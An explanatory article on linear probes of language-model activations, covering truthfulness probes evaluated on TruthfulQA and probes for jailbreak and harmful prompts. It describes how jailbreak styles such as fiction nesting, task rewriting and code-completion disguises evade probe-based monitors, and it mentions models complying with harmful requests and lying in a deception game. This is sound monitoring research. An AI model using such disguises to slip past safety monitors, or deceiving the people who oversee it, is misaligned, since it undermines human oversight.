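# Linear probes for jailbreak prompts and for truthful answers on TruthfulQA

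## What a linear probe is and which classes it is asked to separate

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network, the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. If the total reliably falls on one side of the threshold for one kind of input and on the other side for another kind, the activations contain information about the difference in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

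Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the technique for image classifiers, fitting a separate probe to each layer to measure how well that layer's output already separated the classes. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without influencing it.

Researchers have since trained probes on language models for many properties. Two that clearly matter for safety are whether a prompt is an attempt to get harmful help from the model and whether an answer is true. Probes for truth are usually tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The mathematics is short and the same in both cases, but it is harder to know what a trained probe responds to, because it will use any difference between the two sets of training examples that people chose for it.

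### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In many of the models that probing studies use, each vector has a few thousand entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, an influential study of truthfulness probes, describe this process as a running sum in which each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, an idea that the Bau Lab, in its course notes, credits to a post by the AI company Anthropic.

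Within a layer, components called attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's, and another component processes each token's vector separately. In GPT-style models, attention lets a token's vector draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The last token's vector can therefore reflect the whole text, and the model uses that vector after the final layer to predict the next token.

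An activation here is the vector for one token at one layer. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 640 activations in the residual stream alone.

These activations contain no information about the prompt that wasn't already in its text. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same photograph printed as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the photograph. A network's layers similarly rearrange information until simple operations can use it. A successful probe therefore shows that the model's processing has put the property, or something correlated with it, into an easily usable form.

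### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression is one of the two standard methods. It turns an activation x into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The list w holds one weight for each entry of x, and w · x is the sum of each entry times its weight. The constant b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that positive examples get probabilities near 1 and negative examples get probabilities near 0. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that aim at physical harm, uses a probe of this form and flags an input when p is at least 0.5, or equivalently when w · x + b is at least 0. Finding the best weights is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so training does not get stuck in a poor local solution.

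The other standard method is the difference-of-means direction. It needs no training in the usual sense. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts one average from the other:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

A new example again gets the score w · x. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fits such a direction from 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses the alternative name "mass-mean" and points out that the method has an advantage when the training data comes in matched pairs, because the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair have in common.

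As a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmful prompts have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two benign prompts have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The harmful mean is (4, 2), the benign mean is (1, 0), and the direction from the benign mean to the harmful mean is (3, 2). An activation (x₁, x₂) therefore scores 3x₁ + 2x₂.

| Prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 1) | 11 |
| Harmful | (5, 3) | 21 |
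| Benign | (1, 1) | 5 |
| Benign | (1, −1) | 1 |
| New prompt | (2, 2) | 10 |

The harmful mean scores 16 and the benign mean scores 3, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 9.5. All four training prompts fall on the correct side. The new prompt scores 10, so the probe narrowly flags it as harmful. With the threshold at the midpoint, the probe picks the class whose mean is nearer. The new prompt, at (2, 2), is 2 units from the harmful mean and about 2.24 from the benign one.

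Logistic regression could have left the new prompt unclassified. Without a penalty on large weights, it approaches the line x₁ = 2, which separates the four training prompts with the widest possible margin, and the new prompt lies exactly on that line. So two probes can classify every training example correctly and still differ on the next one, as these two do, with directions about 34 degrees apart.

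This freedom is greater in thousands of dimensions. When an activation has more entries than there are training examples, as is often the case with a few hundred prompts, some set of weights will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe overfitted in this way would give meaningless readings. Researchers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and report results on those.

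### Choosing the layer and the token

Researchers usually choose a layer by trying all of them. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* splits the training data into five parts, trains the probe on four and scores it on the fifth, repeats this for each part, and keeps the layer with the highest average accuracy. Llorente-Saguer picks the layer using 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts that are kept out of both fitting and the final evaluation. A separate set helps because the best of many layers ranks first partly by luck, so its accuracy on the data used to pick it will be slightly too high. Li and colleagues choose from far more candidates, because they fit one probe to the output of each attention head before that output is added to the residual stream. This makes 1,024 probes in LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta.

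Studies also differ in which tokens they use. Many use only the last token, for the reason given above. Others pool, combining many tokens into one vector or one score. Mean pooling takes the average, and for a linear probe, averaging the activations and scoring the result is equivalent to scoring every token and averaging the scores.

Maximum pooling can give different scores depending on whether the maximum is taken over the tokens' scores or over each entry of their activations. Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the direction is (3, 2), as in the example. The tokens score 9 and 6, so the highest score is 9 and the mean is 7.5, both below the threshold of 9.5. Llorente-Saguer's version takes the maximum of each entry separately, which gives (3, 3). This vector matches neither token, and its score of 15 is above the threshold. A threshold fitted under one pooling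 rule is therefore of little use under another. Bajwa and Poesio also test attention pooling, which learns from the training data how much weight to put on each token, and developers have built more elaborate designs for probes in production.

The choice of tokens affects the probe's direction as well as its scores. Llorente-Saguer fitted one harm direction to the maximum over a prompt's tokens and another to the last token, at the same layer of the same models. Both separated harmful from benign prompts well, but they were about 73 degrees apart. One successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has a single harm direction.

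Researchers also have to decide which tokens a probe may use. Bajwa and Poesio train a deception probe on pairs in which the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation, tells the model to be either honest or deceptive. They exclude the tokens of that instruction because the probe could otherwise just detect the word "deceptive".

### Accuracy, AUROC and false alarms

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. It depends on the mix of classes and on where the threshold is set, both of which have little to do with the activations. For example, if nine in ten test prompts are harmful, a rule that flags every prompt is 90% accurate.

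AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is what random guessing gives and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose the probe from the example gives two unseen harmful prompts the scores 14 and 8, and two unseen benign prompts the scores 9 and 2. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful–benign pairs (14 against 9, 14 against 2, 8 against 2) and lower in the other (8 against 9), so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy at the threshold of 9.5 also happens to be 75%, because the probe misclassifies only the harmful prompt that scores 8.

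If every score rose by 10, as might happen if the new prompts were in a different format from the training prompts, the AUROC would stay at 0.75 because the order would not change. Accuracy would drop to 50% because all four prompts would exceed the threshold.

Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because no single threshold is comparable across kinds of probe or across datasets. But anyone who uses a probe has to set a threshold, and one set on one dataset can work badly on another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences against jailbreaks, a probe with its threshold set to block 1% of a general collection of instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark.

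A third figure, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, is closer to practical use. The researcher sets the threshold so that only 1% of negative examples score above it, then measures the share of positive examples that do. AUROC takes all thresholds into account, including many that would produce far too many false positives, so a classifier can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at a strict threshold. Llorente-Saguer found that a safety classifier with nine billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at 1% false positives.

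Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a busy service. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful and a probe catches 80% of the harmful ones at that rate, 100,000 prompts will produce 80 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate is also hard to estimate on small test sets. With only 100 benign prompts, a single unusual prompt determines the 1% threshold.

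### What TruthfulQA counts as true

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. They chose questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief or misconception. They were looking for imitative falsehoods, their term for false statements that a language model is likely to produce because they are common in human writing. They tested draft questions on the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Using what they had learned, they wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Models have improved a great deal since then.

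Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. The true answers about where Walt Disney's body is include, at various levels of detail, that it was cremated and that it lies in Forest Lawn Memorial Park. Lin and colleagues found many of the false answers by searching the internet for misconceptions and conspiracy theories, such as claims that Disney's body is frozen or that it lies under Disneyland.

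In TruthfulQA, a claim has to be literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful. The true class therefore mixes facts with noncommittal answers. An outside researcher chose between one true and one false answer for each of 100 questions and disagreed with the benchmark on 7% of them, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the researcher's mistakes.

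To train probes, Li and colleagues paired each question in the benchmark with each of its answers, which gave 5,918 pairs labeled true or false. They ran each pair through the model as one text and took activations at the last token. The questions have on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers, so a classifier that called every answer false would be right about 56% of the time. That is a fairer baseline for accuracy on the full set than the 50% of random guessing.

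Studies use different versions of TruthfulQA. Many of the reference answers are paraphrases of one another, which makes it easier to pick the right answer from a list without knowing it. In 2025 Lin and colleagues released a version with one true and one false answer per question, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. The current file holds 790 such pairs because 27 questions lack a suitable false answer (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, *Judging by the Cover*, 2026). The true and false answers still differ in wording in ways that a classifier can use to tell them apart without access to the model.

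Li and colleagues' probes classify the activations that a model computes while processing answers written by people, not by the model. A high score shows that true and false reference answers produce different activations, but leaves open whether the same probe would catch a false answer that the model itself gives, perhaps because it has learned the misconception that the question is about. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the probe would. It studied models playing a game that involves deception and found that truth probes did not consistently rank the models' actual lies.

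Papers on "truth" or "lying" also use labels other than factual truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a lie relative to the model's default belief. It samples five answers to each question under an ordinary helpful-assistant instruction and discards questions where the assistant's answer does not match the facts. When the model then plays a role, any response that contradicts its default answer counts as a lie. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is therefore not lying under this definition, even though its answer would be labeled false on TruthfulQA.

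Even with clean labels, a probe trained only on cases where the model answers honestly could be tracking either the correct answer or the answer the model gives, because the two are the same in those cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* treats this as a central problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or how likely a statement is. A probe that tracks likelihood should, if anything, do worse on TruthfulQA, since Lin and colleagues looked for questions whose false answers are common in human text.

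### Three labels that pass for "jailbreak"

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. In the probing literature, the word covers at least three different labels. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of attacks, stores all three for each attack: the goal, the prompt sent to the model, and whether the model complied. In one record, the goal is a phishing email that tricks people into giving away their login details, the prompt presents this request as security research, and a flag shows that the model complied.

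A probe trained on the goals detects harmful requests stated in plain words. A probe trained on the wrapped prompts detects disguised harmful requests, or possibly just the disguise. A probe trained on the flag predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed.

Telling harm from disguise requires examples of each without the other. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) provides them in its dataset WildJailbreak, which has four kinds of prompt: plain harmful, plain benign, disguised harmful and disguised benign. The disguised benign prompts apply the same jailbreak tactics to harmless requests. If every elaborate role-play scenario in a training set hides a harmful request, a probe can do very well by detecting elaborate scenarios instead of harm. Some studies use existing labels. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) uses a public dataset of prompts marked "jailbreak"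 or "benign", so what its classifiers learn to separate depends on how the dataset's compiler assigned those labels.

Jailbreak success depends on the model as well as the prompt, so the same prompt may work on one model and fail on another. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trains probes to predict success from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model replies. All of its prompts were jailbreak attempts, half successful and half not, so a probe that responded only to harmful intent would do no better than chance.

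Labelling a jailbreak as successful also requires a judge. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines the attack success rate as the percentage of attempts that elicit the harmful behaviour, and reports that with some earlier scoring methods this rate could shift by up to 30% depending only on how long a reply the model was allowed to write. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. Agreement ranged from 56% for matching refusal phrases to 90.7% for the best language model. The HarmBench judge, which supplied the labels for *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, agreed with the experts 78.3% of the time. If it was about as accurate there, roughly a fifth of the labels used for those probes are wrong.

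Hardly any study labels a prompt by what its writer was really after. Most take harmful prompts from one collection and benign prompts from another, so that the label is in effect the name of the source. Five collections come up again and again:

- AdvBench contains 520 direct harmful instructions, with no disguise.
- HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 harmful behaviours. Of these, 200 are short, self-contained requests, and the others involve copyrighted text, additional context or images.
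- JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching topics, such as a plan for a fake charity and a question about businesses that misused donations.
- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe counterparts.
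- Alpaca, the training data for Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), contains 52,000 general instructions that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. It often supplies the benign class.

These collections overlap. Of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, 18 come from AdvBench, and Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's short requests partly on AdvBench. Testing an AdvBench-trained probe on either of the others therefore doesn't test it on an entirely new kind of request. The choice of benign prompts matters at least as much. When AdvBench is paired with Alpaca, the blunt requests for help with crimes differ from the everyday tasks in topic, style and origin as well as in harm. The safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest often differ by a few words.

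*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured how much a probe's score can depend on the source of a prompt. It applied two probes built to detect harmful prompts to two collections of harmless prompts, where a pure harm detector should have an AUROC near 0.5. The probes had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.87. The second probe separated the two sources better than it separated harmful from benign prompts within a single benchmark, where its AUROC was 0.64.

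## Accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset

Researchers usually start by testing a probe's accuracy on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. For truthfulness, later studies build on a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, who randomly split 5,918 question-answer pairs 4:1 into a training set and a validation set (about 4,734 and 1,184 pairs). For each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 attention heads, they fitted a logistic regression to the head's output at the last token and measured its accuracy on the validation pairs.

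Probes on many heads in each layer did no better than chance, but a minority did much better, and the best, on a head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. Always answering "false" would have scored about 56%. A head's output in this model has only 128 entries, so even a small part of the model's computation can contain a good deal of information about which reference answers are true. The true and false answers still overlapped heavily when Li and colleagues plotted the best head's activations. A second probe, restricted to directions at right angles to the first, also beat chance, so more than one direction contained the information.

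LLaMA-7B is long out of date, but the ways the researchers split the data and picked the best probe recur in newer experiments and affect what those experiments' figures mean.

### Splitting by answer or by question

Li and colleagues describe splitting the data for the probing experiment by question-answer pair rather than by question. Each question has about seven answers, so nearly every validation answer would have had several other answers to the same question in the training set. For example, the training set might contain the answer that Disney's body was cremated, while the validation set contains the same answer with the name of the cemetery added. A probe could then get some validation answers right by matching them to near-copies in its training set.

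This probably did not raise the 83.3% by much, because a probe with 128 weights and a constant, fitted to more than 4,700 examples, can memorize few individual answers. The risk is greater for probes on a whole residual-stream activation, which has thousands of entries. Li and colleagues avoided the problem in their later experiments on steering with the truthful direction by splitting the data by question.

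Splitting by answer can also lower a probe's score. Suppose a dataset has exactly one true and one false answer per question, and the split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe that memorized the training answer and gave a similar score to anything about the same question would misclassify the test answer, which has the opposite label. Keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the split removes both effects.

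Probes still work on TruthfulQA questions they were not trained on. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the difference-of-means direction to just 50 questions and tested it on others. For each test question, they used the direction to score one true answer and several false ones, then chose the highest-scoring answer. In five models with one to eight billion parameters, this method chose the true answer for 72% to 81% of the questions. A logistic regression trained on the same examples came within about two percentage points of that. Overlap between training and test questions therefore can't be the main reason probes do well on this benchmark.

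### Choosing the best of many probes

Li and colleagues ranked the heads by validation accuracy and reported the top head's accuracy on the same set, so the 83.3% figure is probably a little too high.

The size of this effect depends on the number of candidates and, above all, on the size of the validation set. If all 1,024 probes guessed at random and independently on 1,184 answers, each probe's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points around 50%, and the best probe would typically score about 55%, far below 83%. Selection probably added a point or two, because only a few heads had accuracies close to the best. Li and colleagues also trained one probe on the outputs of all the heads together, which required no choice among heads, and it reached 84.4%.

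Picking the layer with the highest test accuracy can inflate the reported accuracy when the test set is small. With 80 test answers, random guessing averages 50% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. A typical model has 32 layers, and if probes on each layer and on the input all guessed independently, the best of the 33 would score a little over 60%. The effect is smaller in practice because each layer adds to the output of the one before, so the layers are not independent.

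### Newer probes on TruthfulQA

Aiersilan (2026) used test sets of about that size to study three newer models in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. Quantized models store their weights at reduced precision, here 4 bits each, so that they can run on cheap hardware. Aiersilan paired the correct answer to each TruthfulQA question with one randomly chosen false answer, capped the set at 400 answers, and used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. At every layer of each model, Aiersilan compared a linear probe with a non-linear one, a small neural network with two hidden layers. The figures below are for the best layer, averaged over three runs.

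| Model | Linear probe, accuracy | Non-linear probe, accuracy | Linear probe, AUROC | Non-linear probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.5% | 81.3% | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.0% | 82.1% | 0.904 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 83.3% | 0.915 | 0.925 |

The accuracies are close to the 83.3% reported in 2023. The comparison is rough because these probes had only about 280 training examples and a baseline of 50%, but the results show no sign that newer models of this size make TruthfulQA much easier for a probe. The differences within the table are too small to rank the models, since one answer in a test set of 80 changes accuracy by 1.25 points.

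Aiersilan concludes that the signal for truthfulness is approximately linear because the two kinds of probe performed almost equally well. That may be right, but 280 examples are a weak test of it. The non-linear probe has about a million weights and would need far more data to learn a complicated pattern that a linear probe misses. Still, the results show that a linear probe is good enough at this scale.

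Aiersilan picked the best layer by the same AUROC that the table reports, and stratified the split by class, apparently without keeping answers to the same question together. Neither choice seems to have mattered much. According to Aiersilan, using one fixed layer per model for all the datasets would lower AUROC by at most 0.02, and with one true and one false answer per question, splitting by answer is as likely to lower AUROC as to raise it.

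The choice of dataset matters more. The same procedure gave AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, and above 0.99 on HaluEval-QA, whose false answers come from a language model. On HaluEval-QA, a single number from the first layer, measuring how widely the last token spreads its attention, gave 0.87 to 0.94. The true and false answers in HaluEval-QA may therefore differ in some way that has little to do with truth, because the first layer has done very little processing and the spread of attention also depends on simple properties such as text length. Aiersilan suggests instead that attention narrows when the supplied evidence supports the answer.

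Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report higher figures for TruthfulQA in *DePass*. Their linear truthfulness probes for TruthfulQA and for CounterFact, a set of simple factual statements, were reportedly often more than 90% accurate in the middle to late layers. Their main purpose was to trace a probe's score back to the prompt. DePass splits each activation into a sum of parts, one for each input token, and follows these parts through the layers. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum, so it can be split in the same way to give each token's share of the score.

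Hong and colleagues used this to find misleading words. They added false information to multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions, which cut the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 66.1% to 33.1%. Hiding the tokens that contributed most to the "untruthful" score raised it to 46.5%. An earlier method, which hides tokens whose own activations look untruthful, reached 43.6%, but it did better than the new method on TruthfulQA with both Qwen2 models. Hiding any part of a misleading passage would presumably also recover some accuracy, so the experiment is better evidence that the probe's score is useful than that it measures truth.

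### Whether models "know" more than they say

Results like these have encouraged the idea that language models know more than they say. Li and colleagues reported a difference of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of their probes and the accuracy of the answers that LLaMA-7B generated. They took this as a sign of a major gap between the information inside the model and what appears in its output. (Their tables imply an even larger difference: they put the unmodified model at 31.6% truthful answers, about 52 points below the best head.)

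The two accuracies come from different tasks. The probe labels human-written answers as true or false, and random guessing gets about half of these right. The model has to write its own answer, which a separate language model, fine-tuned as a judge, marks as true or false, so the 50% baseline doesn't apply. Recognizing a right answer can be easier than producing one, as when someone who can't recall the capital of Australia recognizes that "Canberra" is right. The probe also learned from thousands of labelled TruthfulQA answers, while the model had no training on what the benchmark counts as true.

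The probe's accuracy is also measured per answer, while the model's is measured per question. If its mistakes were independent, a probe that labeled 83.3% of answers correctly would label all seven answers to a typical question correctly only 28% of the time. So a 40-point difference between the two figures doesn't measure the model's hidden knowledge, though the model may still have some.

A fairer comparison scores the same candidate answers with both the probe and the model's output, then checks which ranks the true answer first more often. The simplest output score is the probability the model assigns to each answer. Armstrong and colleagues compared their direction with this score, adjusted for answer length. On TruthfulQA, choosing the answer with the highest adjusted probability was correct for 29% to 40% of questions, while choosing by the direction was correct for 72% to 81%. The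 direction was also more accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 10 to 32 percentage points.

The direction's lead was largest on TruthfulQA, where the model tends to favour common human falsehoods. The probability of an answer reflects how people write as well as what is true, and on this benchmark the two conflict. A direction fitted to labelled examples can correct for that, but not necessarily by using knowledge about the question. The true answers may be worded differently from the false ones, for instance more cautiously. Activations alone can't settle this, so a classifier given only the text is needed to measure how well surface cues distinguish true answers from false ones.

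A claim about what models know should also hold for the answers they write themselves. In a small test of this, Armstrong and colleagues had a model generate five answers to each of a set of trivia questions, then used the direction fitted on science questions to pick one. The picks were right 35.3% of the time, slightly less than the 36.0% for the model's default answer. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have scored 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the result to the difference in format between short textbook answers and the model's longer ones. If they are right, the direction was sensitive to format, which a general detector of correctness should not be.

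Probes trained on a model's own answers do better than this. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on activations at the exact tokens that state the answer, and it detected errors better than existing methods. Four studies from 2026 measure, in different ways, how much of such a probe's success a user could match without examining the model's activations, by using the model's confidence or the difficulty of the question.

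- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence of the output removed 60.3% of the signal in activation probes, on average across 14 models. What was left depended on the model's architecture and training, and output-based methods could not recover it.
- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used output signals. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004.
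- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe for correct answers with simple features of the prompt, such as which category the question came from. The probe's accuracy was only 2.4 points higher across all items, less than the variation between test folds, and 2.5 points lower on obscure questions.
- *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to predict early in a model's reasoning whether its answer would be correct. Once the baseline included the difficulty of the question, activations added little across questions. They could still distinguish a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question.

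On its own, the activation-based detector did better on the database task than on the multiple-choice questions. But for the Qwen model, knowing only which identifier the question was about already gave an AUROC of 0.98, so the detector could add almost nothing. A high AUROC for a probe on its own is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain any extra information.

Comparing answers to the same question is the cleaner design because it holds question difficulty constant. Some signal remains in that comparison, which is encouraging for probes. These studies support the modest claim that activations often contain some information about correctness that the output does not show, but usually not much. They give little support to the idea that models routinely have the right answer internally but write the wrong one. The apparent gap is largest on TruthfulQA, which is a poor benchmark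 for estimating how often this happens.

### Harmful and benign prompts

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* also gives a reason to expect better results from probes for harmful prompts than from probes for truthful answers. A model may have no internal representation of whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the world. But the model itself decides whether to refuse, so its late activations must contain that decision in some form. A probe for harmful prompts can use it whenever the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the benign ones.

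In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn harmful prompts from AdvBench into safe prompts on the same topics. For example, a request about how to steal personal information became one about how to protect it. They held out 30% of the 400 samples and trained probes on the last token at every layer. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy approached 99% after about the tenth of the model's 32 layers. Three kinds of probe, including one based on the difference between class means, gave similar results.

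Matching the topics makes this a better test than comparing AdvBench with everyday instructions. The classes still differ in individual words, such as "steal" and "protect", and in who wrote them, because GPT-4 rewrote only the safe prompts. The test set is also too small to distinguish a very good probe from a nearly perfect one. If the 400 samples are single prompts, 99% accuracy means about one mistake in 120 test prompts.

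The probes could be detecting harm or the model's coming refusal. He and colleagues looked at which words each probe's direction would make the model more likely to produce. For the direction given by the difference between class means, the safe side made words such as "Sure" and "certain" more likely, and the harmful side did the same for "cannot" and "Sorry". He and colleagues see this as confirmation that the direction represents safety, but it fits at least as well with a direction that represents whether the model is about to comply. However, the probes reached 99% accuracy well before words like "Sure" and "Sorry" became readable around the 18th layer, which is some evidence that the probes don't detect only refusal.

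He and colleagues then applied the same probes to jailbreaks made with seven methods, using prompts that had succeeded. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes called most of them safe. In Llama-2-7B, three methods kept that label in every layer:

- DeepInception, which hides the request inside layers of fiction
- ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and puts it inside a task such as filling in a table
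- CodeChameleon, which turns the request into a code-completion problem

The probes classified prompts from two other methods, AutoDAN and PAIR, as harmful by the final layers. Both methods use automated search to refine their prompts.

According to He and colleagues, jailbreaks work by making harmful prompts look safe to the model. But the probes were trained only on plain requests and their safe counterparts, so they may simply have misclassified long, disguised prompts unlike their training data. The 99% accuracy would not have revealed this problem.

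The results also fit the idea that the probes track refusal. In an AutoDAN example from He and colleagues, the model apologized before giving the harmful instructions. With DeepInception, it complied from the start. If a probe that reads the last token of the prompt tracked the first words of the reply, it would label the AutoDAN prompt harmful and the DeepInception prompt safe. He and colleagues also found that prompts with a higher "safe" score tended to produce more activity in an attention head linked to compliance and less in one linked to refusal. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 in the five models they tested. This is useful for predicting what the model will do next, but it is a serious weakness in a jailbreak detector because the probe fails on the attacks that work best.

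*NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a visual tool that helps security experts see where in a model a jailbreak takes effect. The tool uses a linear probe at each layer, trained on 3,600 prompts from the attack-enhanced part of SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. That part covers five kinds of attack, including human-written jailbreaks. On 400 validation prompts, the lowest accuracy in the early layers was 76%. Accuracy passed 90% after the 15th layer and peaked at 93% in the 28th, with a margin of error on the peak of about 2.5 points either way.

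The 93% accuracy on disguised prompts and the 99% on plain ones may not measure the same thing, so the gap does not necessarily show that disguised prompts are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues call the positive class "toxic" but do not define the term. All the prompts come from a collection of attacks, and the tool's plots compare successful jailbreaks with unsuccessful ones. The probes may therefore be predicting jailbreak success rather than separating harmful prompts from benign ones.

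If so, the 76% accuracy in the early layers is less impressive than it looks. In a case study with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the most effective of the five attacks lowered the model's safety score only to 0.66. If that score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, always predicting that the attack would fail would be right about two-thirds of the time or more, without using the activations. The rise from 76% to 93% across the layers is more informative because the prompts and labels are the same at each layer. It suggests that the difference between the classes is easier for a probe to detect in the later layers, though it doesn't show what that difference is.

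### What a held-out score can establish

A probe that had only memorized its training set would do no better than chance on held-out examples. Aiersilan's probes classify 80% of unseen TruthfulQA answers correctly, so the activations must contain something that differs between true and false answers throughout the dataset.

A probe can classify held-out examples accurately by detecting any regular difference between the classes. Suppose that every safe prompt in a dataset were slightly more formal than its harmful counterpart because GPT-4 had written it. The held-out prompts would have the same difference, so a probe that detected only formality would pass the test. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of the accuracy but would not show what caused it.

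Armstrong and colleagues found that, in three small models, a direction fitted on TruthfulQA beat the model's own answer probabilities on other TruthfulQA questions by 38 to 45 points. A direction fitted on science questions worked well on science questions but beat the answer probabilities on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points. In two of the three models, the two directions were nearly at right angles. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent several kinds of correctness separately, but the results would be the same if each direction mostly captured how the wrong answers in its own benchmark were written.

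## What can be predicted from the text alone

When two classes differ consistently, the difference often shows in their wording, so a classifier can find it without using the language model. Researchers therefore train a second classifier on the text of the same examples, without the activations. If this text-only baseline does nearly as well as the probe, the probe's high score is weak evidence that the model represents truth or harm. For example, if a probe classifies 99% of test prompts correctly and a classifier that only counts words gets 97%, any evidence that the activations add information must come from the 3% that the word counter gets wrong.

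### How text-only baselines work

Most text-only baselines count words. A common method, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), turns each text into a list with one number per word in the vocabulary. The number is higher if the word occurs often in the text and lower if many other texts contain it. A logistic regression then fits one weight per word, which makes it the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations. It can learn that "kill" is a suspicious word, but word counts are a poor guide to who or what the user wants to kill.

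*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* turns the comparison into a rule. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both the best text classifier and the strategy of always guessing the more common class. The margin is

h_adds = best probe accuracy − best baseline accuracy,

in percentage points. The baselines include TF-IDF on words and word pairs, and a classifier that uses simple counts such as the length of the question, the number of capitalized words and whether the question mentions a year.

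What a comparison between a probe and a text-only baseline shows depends on the baseline. A model computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe. A second language model fine-tuned on the labels would also be text-only, but it would have its own knowledge of the world, so a probe that only tied with it could still be detecting truth. Beating a word counter shows only that the probe uses something that word counts miss, which might be word order.

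If a probe scores no better than a classifier that uses only word counts, that doesn't prove the probe relies on the same cues, since two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons. To test whether a probe relies on a cue, researchers need texts in which the cue doesn't predict the label.

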